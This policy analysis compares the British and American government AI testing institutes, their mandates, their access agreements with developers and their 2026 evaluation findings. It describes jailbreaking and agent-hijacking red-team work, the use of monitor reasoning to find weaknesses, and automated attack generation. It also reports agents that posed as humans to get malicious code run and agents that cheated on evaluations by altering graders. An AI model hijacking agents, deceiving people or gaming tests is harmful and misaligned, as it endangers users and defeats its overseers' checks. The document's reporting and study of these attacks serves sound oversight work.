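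AP compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. Publishing AI test results can be more dangerous, because attackers could use them in a way they can't use crash data. But companies in both industries have more reason to fix weaknesses that their customers can read about. An institute with no power to block a release therefore loses much of its leverage over developers when it can't publish, and must rely on the few officials who see its findings to act on them.

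Secrecy also makes political interference harder to detect. By November, officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told AP. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. If CAISI published regularly, outsiders could compare its reports from before and after the change.

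Britain's AISI published its cyber results for Mythos Preview while working with the National Cyber Security Centre. It withholds the details of its work on dual-use science, where a published method could do more harm. This suggests that an institute can work closely with security partners and still publish, and that the American halt had more to do with a contest inside one administration than with anything the NSA needed.

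A narrow institute would still lose more from such a halt. Nearly everything it produces bears on national security, so one instruction can stop almost all of its public work. An institute that also studied emotional dependence or hiring bias could keep publishing on those subjects, though that work would do little to help a hospital that needs to know which models can break into its network.

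## Why developers give access before release

Security agencies can help an institute test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to share it. The case for a narrow mandate assumes that developers share more with an institute that studies only catastrophic risks, because it would not produce awkward findings on subjects such as bias or emotional dependence.

### What an access agreement contains

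CAISI's agreements with developers are memorandums of understanding, which set out what each side intends to do. According to NIST's March 2026 presentation, the memorandums give the centre access to models before and after release, permission to attack them, and a confidential way of sharing the results.

CAISI needs permission because companies' terms of service generally forbid customers to attack safeguards. A customer who sent thousands of prompts about anthrax would probably lose their account. The memorandums waive those terms so that CAISI's staff can jailbreak a model, or trick it into ignoring its safety rules. Developers use the results to improve their safeguards, and CAISI uses them to improve its methods.

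The memorandums give CAISI no veto over a release. NIST said only that the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would support "voluntary product improvements", so a developer could ignore a finding or stop sharing its models. NIST also said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's new orders to CAISI, so a change in CAISI's mandate can lead to new terms of access.

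The British arrangements are voluntary too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows in unusual detail how much access they can involve. In May 2025, AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping with biological weapons. ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, "helpful-only" versions of its models with some refusals removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the written reasoning of the models that monitor for dangerous conversations. It switched off some defences so that AISI could attack the others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

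A tester who can read a monitor's reasoning sees why it caught one prompt and missed another, and so needs fewer attempts to find a weakness. Real attackers don't get this help, so a tester's success may overstate what an outsider could do. By the end of the work, AISI thought that anyone developing a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any dangerous question, would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban them before they finished.

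### What developers gain

The most obvious benefit is skilled help. In July 2025, CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. They first thought other protections made the flaws harmless, but then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

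AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses by changing the product's software, and others by changing how it enforced its policies or by training its classifiers further. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic also says it values what governments know about national security, including cybersecurity and intelligence. Companies can hire hackers more easily than people who know what foreign spies are currently attempting.

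Outside testing also makes a company's safety claims about its models more believable. Anthropic lists AISI and CAISI among its outside evaluators on a page about keeping its voluntary commitments. Companies may want this credibility most when their reputations are suffering. OpenAI offered the American institute early access in the summer of 2024, after disbanding a team that worked on controlling "superintelligent" AI. Dataconomy (2024) interpreted the offer as a response to criticism of OpenAI's safety record.

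The third attraction is political. CAISI is officially the industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, under a single set of national rules that would incorporate those several states have already enacted. A company that has worked with the federal tester for years would presumably prefer that to a separate tester in each state. Official descriptions of the relationship have also become friendlier. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes the centre's job as protecting American companies from security risks such as hackers.

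### What access costs them

Testing takes engineers' time, and a serious fault found late can delay a launch. OpenAI built special versions of its systems for AISI, which must have taken people away from other work. OpenAI reduced the risk of delay by letting the tests continue across several releases, and said this also produced better results than a single test before launch.

Access also creates a risk of leaks. A helpful-only model or an explanation of how the monitors work would be valuable to a criminal. Each additional person or computer with access makes a leak a little more likely.

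The findings can embarrass developers. In December 2025, the British government's technology department, DSIT, reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the safeguards were improving. Rivals can quote such findings, and politicians can use them to argue for new laws.

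Security findings can also lead governments to act against a developer. In June 2026, the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after claiming that someone could jailbreak them. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to end the dispute. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that British ministers will amend a cybersecurity bill to cover loss of control and the reporting of serious AI incidents.

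Limiting institutes to catastrophic risks would spare developers little of this. It would prevent an embarrassing government report on biased hiring, but governments are more likely to block a model because it can hack into a power station than because it ranks job applications unfairly.

### How a wider scope would change the terms

A wider remit would affect some terms of an access agreement more than others. Early access matters most when a release could give criminals a dangerous ability. It matters less for bias, because the harm usually builds up over many uses. Developers also keep adjusting a model's behaviour until launch, so an early test for bias may be out of date by release. An institute could do much of this work on the public version.

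Emotional dependence is even harder to study before release because it can take months to develop. The best evidence would be users' conversations, which a developer would probably be more reluctant to share than a model because of privacy law and the risk of losing customers' trust. An institute with a broad mandate might therefore want less early access but more user data.

The waiver that permits attacks would need only small changes. Asking a chatbot to plan a fraud usually breaks the terms of service, so the waiver would have to cover fraud as well as weapons and hacking. Asking it to rank job applications is ordinary use, which the terms already allow.

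Confidentiality would be harder to maintain. When an institute finds a working jailbreak, it and the developer both want to keep the method secret until the developer fixes the flaw. If the institute found that a model gave women's job applications lower scores, the developer might still want secrecy, but rejected applicants and the employers using the model would have good reason to want the evidence, and some could use it in court. A developer might respond by sharing less or by asking for control over what the institute publishes.

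Developers would also be less reassured by the institute's inability to block a release if its scope were wider. Regulators can already penalise companies for discrimination or misleading customers, and an institute that studied those harms would produce evidence regulators could use. Some developers would therefore probably prefer a narrow institute.

In a 2024 post on third-party testing, Anthropic expressed a related preference for precisely scoped tests, so that small companies could afford to pass them. Its concern was the burden of testing, and a precise test can still cover a risk that isn't catastrophic, such as bias. OpenAI's 2025 account mentions the institutes' expertise and the trust that outside testing creates, but doesn't mention a narrow remit as a reason for cooperating.

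### Access under broad and narrow mandates

If developers gave access mainly because the institutes' scope was narrow, they would have withheld their models until the mandates narrowed in 2025. Access did start slowly. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had yet to let the British institute test their models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said such testing was difficult to put into practice.

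Access before release became more common while the British and American institutes' mandates were still broad. OpenAI reached an agreement with the British institute in June 2024, and in August OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements with the American institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* said that the work would cover "a range of risk areas". NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that the two institutes then tested o1 together before its release that December.

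Supporters of a narrow mandate can reply that access became deeper after the British institute adopted a security focus. Kyle announced that focus and the institute's new name in February 2025, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. AISI began working on OpenAI's biological safeguards three months later.

The order of events fits the argument, but there are other explanations. Anthropic says that its work with the institutes started as consultations and grew into continuing access at several stages of a model's development. Trust between organisations usually grows this way, and it could have done so under either mandate. OpenAI was building new safeguards in 2025, which gave it a reason to want expert attackers that year.

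### The dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did receive the model.

Anthropic didn't publicly explain its decision, but its announcement said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Anthropic was working with the US government to offer the model to more partners at home and abroad. In a letter that month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access.

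Yet a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. OpenAI and Anthropic were dealing with the same institute and the same remit within days of each other, so the remit can't explain why OpenAI shared its model and Anthropic didn't.

Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard.

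The White House reportedly wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. CNA connects the request to a series of incidents in which AI systems broke into real computers. A senior official also told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, AISI would have been allowed to test Astra early only because American agencies had already reviewed it.

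AISI can test a model as an ordinary customer once the model is on public sale. But it wouldn't get a version with the safeguards removed, it wouldn't have permission to attack the safeguards, and criminals could already be using the model. AISI couldn't buy access to Mythos 5.1 at all.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had already reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* credits his lobbying for the reversal. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Narayan described weeks of discussions with the US government and developers, including at a gathering in Scotland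 and at the United Nations in New York.

It isn't clear how much access AISI recovered. Narayan named only Gemini, and the request had reportedly gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of Google's model doesn't show that either company had resumed sharing. Infosecurity Magazine reported more broadly that the administration had blocked all testing bodies outside the United States. If that is right, the Gemini test is better evidence of a reversal. Narayan did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

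### Models as security assets

White House officials were treating advanced models as security assets, to protect at home before sharing them with allies. This was the reason the White House gave, and it was unrelated to which harms AISI studies. It makes some sense, because when a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, American hospitals and power companies are safer if they can fix those flaws before more people have the model.

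But keeping the model from an ally's testers also means losing their help. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If CAISI misses a weakness in a model's safeguards, American users are exposed to it too.

When governments treat models this way, an institute's access depends partly on its country's relations with Washington. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that the United States could see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He calls any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". The quick reversal in October counts against the strongest version of his view, although Washington could make the same request again.

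The politics of that week fit McBride's argument. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed at the United Nations that AISI take a leading role in AI regulation and safety, and Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". But the official who explained the request to Politico didn't mention Burnham's proposal.

Preston Byrne, a lawyer, offered another explanation, suggesting that Britain might get American software sooner if it regulated online speech less heavily. Kyle had already said that AISI did not look into freedom of speech. If Byrne is right, a narrow remit can't protect an institute from American anger about its government's other policies.

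An institute limited to catastrophic risks may be more vulnerable to foreign governments' decisions than a broad one. Governments are most protective of models that are good at hacking or could help make weapons, and those are the abilities such an institute is meant to test. The US government would have much less reason to stop British psychologists from studying a chatbot that anyone can use.

Narayan seemed aware that the new arrangement might not last. When asked about access, he said anyone relying on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about "the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

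### Whether dependence keeps an institute quiet

An institute that needs developers' goodwill may avoid subjects they dislike, even if nobody orders it to. Staff planning next year's research might decide against studying children's attachment to a company's chatbot because they hope to test that company's next model. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, says that an institute relying on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth".

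Britain depends on these companies for more than access to models. The credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to the AI Biosecurity Lab could be worth three times AISI's annual budget. Reid (2026) notes in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, now leads Anthropic's international affairs. Both facts give officials more reasons to stay on good terms with the companies, though neither shows that anyone has influenced AISI's work.

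AISI has nevertheless published findings that developers probably didn't welcome. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, and it named the models behind them, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Indian Express reported that one agent had created false online identities to pose as a human while seeking approval to run malicious code on a live website.

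A month later, OpenAI gave AISI its next flagship model and Anthropic did not. Anthropic's decision is more likely to reflect American policy than retaliation for the disclosure. It also kept Mythos 5.1 from every other foreign organisation, and OpenAI still cooperated after suffering from the same disclosure.

These findings are a limited test of AISI's independence, because they all concern security. A developer that learns about a jailbreak can fix it, so it benefits even though the finding is embarrassing. It might benefit much less from learning that its most popular chatbot makes lonely people more dependent, especially if the only fix would reduce the number of users.

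AISI's 2025 research on how chatbots sway political opinions comes closer to such a test, because the subject falls outside a catastrophe-only mandate and OpenAI still gave the institute deep access that year. But this is only one example, and the public would not know about subjects that staff had quietly decided to avoid. An institute could make such avoidance easier to detect by publishing a list of the harms it intends to study and explaining any later removals.

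### Compelled access in the European Union

Newton-Rex wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. The EU's AI Act goes some way towards this by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to check whether the developer is following the rules or to investigate what the Act calls systemic risks. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing these rules.

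Systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so it could include discrimination. The EU therefore gave the Commission a legal right to access that is not limited to catastrophic risks. The failed 2024 US Senate bill would have combined compulsory testing with a very short list of risks. Legislators can decide which risks to test for separately from whether to make testing compulsory.

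But even a compulsory power has limits. The Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, so it is better suited to testing a model around or after its release than months before. It might not cover a model like Mythos 5.1 while only American organisations could use it. If the US government banned a company from exporting a model, the company could not legally send it to Brussels, even if the EU fined it.

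The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, and according to TNW it still had no access to Mythos 5.1. ENISA lacks the Commission's power to demand a model. Its long wait shows that European bodies without that power can face the same difficulty as AISI, but it is not evidence that the power itself fails.

A legal right to a model would also not guarantee the kind of help OpenAI gave AISI. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says AISI's tests benefited from private tools and details of the safeguards. A company acting under a legal order could hand over only what the law required and send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers. OpenAI's engineers met AISI's testers every week and built them special versions of OpenAI's product because they expected to learn how to improve it.

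## The British and American institutes compared

AISI and CAISI are the best documented of the government institutes. One studies a longer list of harms than the other, so comparing their records is a rough test of whether an institute that studies fewer harms studies them in more depth.

### Many harms or many jobs

An institute can be broad in the kinds of harm it studies or in the kinds of work it does, such as testing models, writing standards and promoting exports. A catastrophe-only mandate restricts only which harms it studies.

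CAISI covers few harms but has many jobs. The commerce secretary gave it six tasks, and President Trump's AI Action Plan added seventeen "taskings", which NIST describes as covering security research, national security evaluations, global competition in AI, the science of measurement, coordination between agencies, and voluntary standards. With money for about 33 posts, the centre could assign fewer than two people to each tasking. The Institute for Progress points out that the plan's recommendations are not binding, but a small office in the Commerce Department cannot easily ignore the president's plan.

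The plan asks NIST as a whole for a wide range of work, including national security tests, technical standards for secure data centres, meetings at least twice a year on evaluation methods, and studies of how much AI raises productivity in fields such as healthcare and agriculture. CAISI also has an agreement to support testing of AI systems that federal agencies may buy.

In March 2026, NIST listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, helping companies deploy American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. The list does not mention weapons or loss of control. Further on, NIST describes four kinds of evaluation, one of which tests for dangerous abilities. The other three measure general abilities such as mathematics, the performance of Chinese models, and how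 well AI agents resist attackers.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists six risk domains in its research agenda. Cyber misuse, dual-use science and autonomous systems roughly match the catastrophe-only list, while criminal misuse, societal resilience and human influence go beyond it. AISI also briefs officials, develops good practice with other countries' institutes, writes free testing software, and supports outside researchers, including 60 projects in an alignment programme that has raised £27 million. Most of this work helps research on AI risk, and nothing in the agenda resembles CAISI's duty to defend American companies against foreign regulation.

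| Work | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber risks | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | A dedicated team | Not named in its list of risks |
| Crime | A dedicated team | Not named in its list of risks |
| Persuasion and manipulation | A dedicated team | Only political bias in foreign models |
| Effects on work | A pilot study of productivity | Studies of productivity and user preferences |
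| Chinese models | Comparisons of cyber ability | Regular evaluations, including of political bias |
| Standards | Good practice shared with other institutes | A main task |
| Trade | No | Represents American interests abroad |

The additional harms AISI covers take up less of its published work than the agenda might suggest. AISI published 41 blog posts between February and late October 2026, and five clearly fall outside a catastrophe-only remit. They cover fraud, voice systems, productivity at work, flattery by chatbots, and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Two others are borderline: a survey of what people use AI agents for and a partnership with Microsoft that includes societal resilience.

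The number of posts is an imperfect measure of effort, because a short announcement counts as much as a year of experiments and AISI keeps much of its biology work private. Still, five of the 41 posts is about an eighth, which makes AISI only moderately broad.

### AISI's cyber results

AISI's best-known test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. An agent starts inside the network with a goal and has to find and combine weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software and reused passwords. A model that is good at exploiting single flaws can still fail if it doesn't notice that a password from one machine opens another.

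In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten. Mythos 5 matched that score in June, as AISI reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model.

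Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, provides clearer evidence of progress. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that no model had completed it when AISI tested GPT-5.5. By June, Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts, and one success is enough to show that a model can do it.

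These scores measure the models rather than the institute. AISI's work has depth only if officials learn something from it that they could not have learned from the developer. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88% of trials and Mythos Preview in 71%. Mythos 5 had no such lead on AISI's networks. The two models tied on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview got slightly further on average in a newer network called Doing Life, and only Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower. Anthropic described Mythos 5's overall lead as modest, and AISI's results suggest it may have had no lead in attacking whole networks.

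AISI was also careful in interpreting its results. Doing Life adds basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, and no model has finished it, although one reached step 21 of 23. Even there, nobody defends the network during the attack, and the system records alarms without acting on them. AISI concluded that Mythos 5 could attack a small, weakly protected company network once already inside, but declined to draw a strong conclusion about industrial systems. An official could use that finding to decide whom to warn first.

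AISI also estimates how fast cyber ability is growing. In May 2026 it reported that the length of the tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every few months, that the doubling had sped up, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. The exact rate matters a great deal for planning. If models can complete two-hour tasks today, they would reach 16-hour tasks in a year with a doubling time of four months, but less than six hours with a doubling time of eight.

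AISI later found that token limits affect how fast models seem to improve, as well as how capable they seem. A tight limit probably holds back the newest models most, so a trend measured under one may understate how fast models are improving. To find this out, AISI needed a team with enough time to test its own methods as well as new models.

### Flaws in safeguards and who gets the credit

AISI was still testing the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic published the model's system card on 9 June. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with filters that usually pass risky requests to a weaker model. Within a few hours of getting access, AISI's red team found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about offensive hacking. Anthropic judged overall that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. The two findings are compatible, because a jailbreak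 that gets one answer may fail during an attack that takes hundreds of steps.

The flaws AISI found in GPT-5.6 were more serious. Penligent, a security company, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, and that these jailbreaks worked on long agent tasks. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to about 80 processors running for a year, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

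In July 2026, Transformer wrote that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. The headings in Anthropic's card are consistent with this. Four sections have AISI in the title, covering cyber ability, safeguards, the model's behaviour, and how well people can monitor its reasoning. No heading names CAISI. That doesn't prove CAISI contributed nothing, because another section covers "additional external testers" without naming them in its title. (A correction in the card credits "CAIS", but this is presumably the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.)

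Penligent's account supports Transformer's report on AISI's role in testing GPT-5.6, but Transformer is the only source for the claim that the model's card doesn't mention CAISI. Anthropic again reported AISI's cyber testing in its later card for Claude Opus 5.

Even if Transformer is right, a missing credit is weak evidence of shallow work, because CAISI shares its results with developers in confidence and the developers decide what to publish. In 2025, OpenAI publicly credited CAISI with finding the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI had the same short list of harms then as in 2026, so the list can't be the reason the credits stopped, if they did.

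### Persuasion research alongside security work

AISI continued its research on persuasion during this cyber work. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published its large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, and another persuasion study with Oxford followed in June 2026.

A remit strictly limited to catastrophic risks would exclude these studies unless ministers counted mass manipulation as a security risk. Some people at AISI seem to count it as one. The Star lists the manipulation of human behaviour, along with cyberattacks and weapons, among the institute's most serious subjects, and Adam Beaumont, then interim director, called AI's mimicry of human behaviour a major fear.

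The *Science* paper suggests that AISI can do serious work outside the catastrophic risks, but that work may have taken researchers away from studying those risks. As of late October 2026, AISI had not posted any results on its blog from the cyber uplift experiment it planned in 2025. The persuasion researchers might have finished that study if AISI had assigned them to it. It is equally possible that AISI finished the study and kept it secret, or dropped it because AI agents now carry out attacks with little human help.

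AISI would probably gain little by ending the excluded work. If staff time is divided in the same proportions as blog posts, the remaining subjects would get about 14% more people. Under the earlier model, in which four times as many people produce twice the depth, that would make the findings only about 7% deeper. The gain could be larger if AISI moved all the freed staff into one understaffed team, such as biology.

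### What CAISI has found

CAISI has produced useful research with far less money. NIST reports that it has evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI has also tested DeepSeek's models for political bias and found that they advance the Chinese Communist Party's narratives.

AISI also studies Chinese models. In July 2026 it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI had independently judged GLM-5.2 roughly level with an American model about six months older. The two institutes measured different abilities, but their similar results make it less likely that either was badly wrong. Later that month they jointly reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed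 models on cyber ability.

CAISI's most distinctive public research is on agent hijacking, the kind of attack it used against ChatGPT Agent. To measure how well models resist it, CAISI built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also built a system that creates attacks, keeps the most successful ones and tries to improve them. A model is more secure if the system has to search more before an attack succeeds.

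CAISI found that ordinary security benchmarks often overstate how safe models are against attackers who adapt. It also found Chinese models more vulnerable to hijacking than American ones. A company choosing a model to read its email would want to know both. But CAISI's predecessor published the first results of the hijacking research in January 2025, five months before the commerce secretary set the current list of harms, so the narrow list didn't prompt the research.

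CAISI was also early to study how agents cheat on tests. An agent might find the answers online or alter the program that marks its work, and so score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. CAISI had published research on this by March 2026, and in July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. An agent that cheats is doing something its testers did not authorise, so this research is also relevant to autonomy, which is missing from CAISI's list.

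Officials can use CAISI's findings to check a developer's. On the hacking test ExploitBench, Anthropic scored its own Claude Opus 4.8 at 40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 34%. CAISI, which sells neither model, also ran the test, and its GLM-5.2 assessment put GPT-5.5 slightly ahead. The gaps are small, and the testers may have used different settings or scoring, so the disagreement isn't evidence that Anthropic favoured its own model.

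### CAISI's influence on the decisions of 2026

CAISI's findings seem to have had little effect on the year's main decisions about American models. Transformer recounts a Politico report that named seven officials involved in the White House's first discussions about Mythos. None of the seven was from CAISI. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

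Officials outside CAISI also led the effort to restore access after the Commerce Department blocked Mythos and Fable. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the department to work with Anthropic. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for terms that industry would prefer. CAISI had a similarly small part when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

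Officials can ignore good research, so these events are poor evidence about the quality of CAISI's tests. They are better evidence against the idea that a narrow mandate makes officials more likely to listen to an institute. Mythos alarmed the White House because of its hacking ability, and cybersecurity is the first risk on CAISI's list.

CAISI had some ties to the White House. CNA cites a report by The Information that in about April 2026 Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to help manage the centre. If that is accurate, two White House officials shared responsibility for CAISI during the disputes over Mythos and GPT-5.6, and it still had little influence. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, a plan that a White House official attributed to poor coordination with the Commerce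 Department.

In Transformer's view, AISI has more influence across its own government than its American counterpart does. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. The American agency CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to the Institute for Progress.

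But Transformer doesn't name a British decision that AISI changed, and British ministers faced no choice like the one over Mythos, an American company's model. The evidence that developers and security experts listen to AISI is stronger than the evidence that ministers do.

### What two cases can show

AISI has more visible results than CAISI, but they differ in many ways besides their mandates. AISI has about six times the funding and has had steadier leadership. A Conservative government created it and a Labour government kept it, while CAISI has been through a change of administration, a change of purpose and the removal of a director after four days. AISI can also publish more freely. With only two institutes and so many differences, nobody can isolate the effect of the mandate.

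AISI also looks stronger on the public record. CAISI has published only a few of the more than 40 evaluations that NIST had counted by May 2026. Some of the rest may be as good as anything from AISI, but outsiders cannot judge them.

Comparing each institute with its own past removes some of these differences. In May 2024, under its original broad mandate, AISI had just over 30 researchers and was already testing AI models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities. By 2026, after ministers had narrowed the remit, it was running much harder tests. But its technical staff had also more than tripled and it had two more years of experience, so it is unclear how much the narrower remit contributed.

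CAISI's past is more informative because its list of harms has stayed the same since June 2025. CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws a month after that list took effect. A year later, it had lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish, and those losses explain its troubles better than the list does.

CAISI shows that an institute can focus on a short list of harms and still not study all of them in depth. It has done good public work on agent security and Chinese models, but has published little on chemistry, and its biology test of GLM-5.2 didn't check whether the answers were accurate. AISI shows that an institute can do deep work on cyber risk while also doing some work on persuasion and fraud. It might have achieved even more without the broader work, so its record doesn't prove that breadth is harmless.

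Supporters of a narrow mandate can rightly object that CAISI is a poor test of their view, because an office with seventeen assigned tasks isn't focused. But its lack of focus comes mainly from the number of tasks it has, rather than the range of harms it studies.

Changing one thing at a time would give better evidence. Obernolte's bill would give CAISI more money and a basis in law without narrowing the range of harms it covers. If CAISI's work then became much deeper, its broad mandate would not have been the main obstacle. British ministers could try the reverse by ending AISI's work on crime and human influence while keeping its budget unchanged. If that work had been holding back the cyber and biology teams, their findings should improve within a year or two.

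## The harms left out and who takes them up

If ministers ended AISI's work on crime and manipulation, the change could be a bad one even if its biology team improved as a result. Leaving a harm out of an institute's mandate does little damage only if another body can deal with it. That body needs legal powers over the companies involved, staff who can test an AI system, and access to the models or data needed for the tests. An equality regulator without engineers, for example, may never find the bias in a hiring tool, and a university team that finds it can't make an employer stop using the tool.

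Bias in automated decisions and the effects of AI on jobs are good test cases, because British ministers have said who is dealing with each.

### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

In his statement on the institute's remit, reproduced by UK Parliament, Kyle left the problem of bias to two other parts of his department's work, the Fairness Innovation Challenge and AI assurance.

The Challenge was a grant competition that the department launched in 2023 with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. It awarded just over £465,000, about 0.7% of AISI's annual funding, according to the UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). The Open University, one of the winners, says only four of 75 bids received money. The competition ended in March 2025, the month after Kyle cited it.

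The four teams did useful work for the money. Coefficient Systems, a software company, tested how language models sort job applications. It wrote eight nearly identical CVs for each of four jobs, changed only the names, and had each model rank the eight CVs 200 times per job. All nine models showed racial and gender bias overall, but the direction varied. One model favoured women and Black candidates for a human resources job but men and Asian candidates for a software engineering job, so testing it on only one job would have been misleading.

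Researchers at King's College London used more than 10,000 patient records to study a model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients. They found that it performed worse for people with short medical histories, including younger patients and emergency admissions. The Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a model that judges whether financial news is good or bad. Its researchers found no significant gap between texts about richer and poorer parts of the world, though the model was inconsistent on real news.

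None of this required an unreleased model or a security clearance. Like other automated bias tests, the CV test is also cheap to repeat. At the Opus 5.5 price, a new model could read the same 6,400 CVs for about $26 if each took 1,000 tokens. Britain has no public body whose job is to run such a test on every major release. Coefficient published its software for anyone to use and hopes to turn it into a commercial product, so the testing may depend on whether employers want to pay for it.

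### AI assurance

AI assurance means outside checks on whether a system does what its maker or user claims, much as auditors check a company's accounts. In September 2025 the UK government published a plan to turn it into a profession, with a skills framework and a fund for new methods.

A year later, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), the group in charge was still working on the skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics, and the fund was only about to open for applications. There had been some progress, including a new Centre for AI Measurement under the National Physical Laboratory, which should make different firms' results easier to compare. But techUK pointed out after the autumn Budget that the plan still had no dedicated funding line, although a separate government purchasing scheme now covers assurance.

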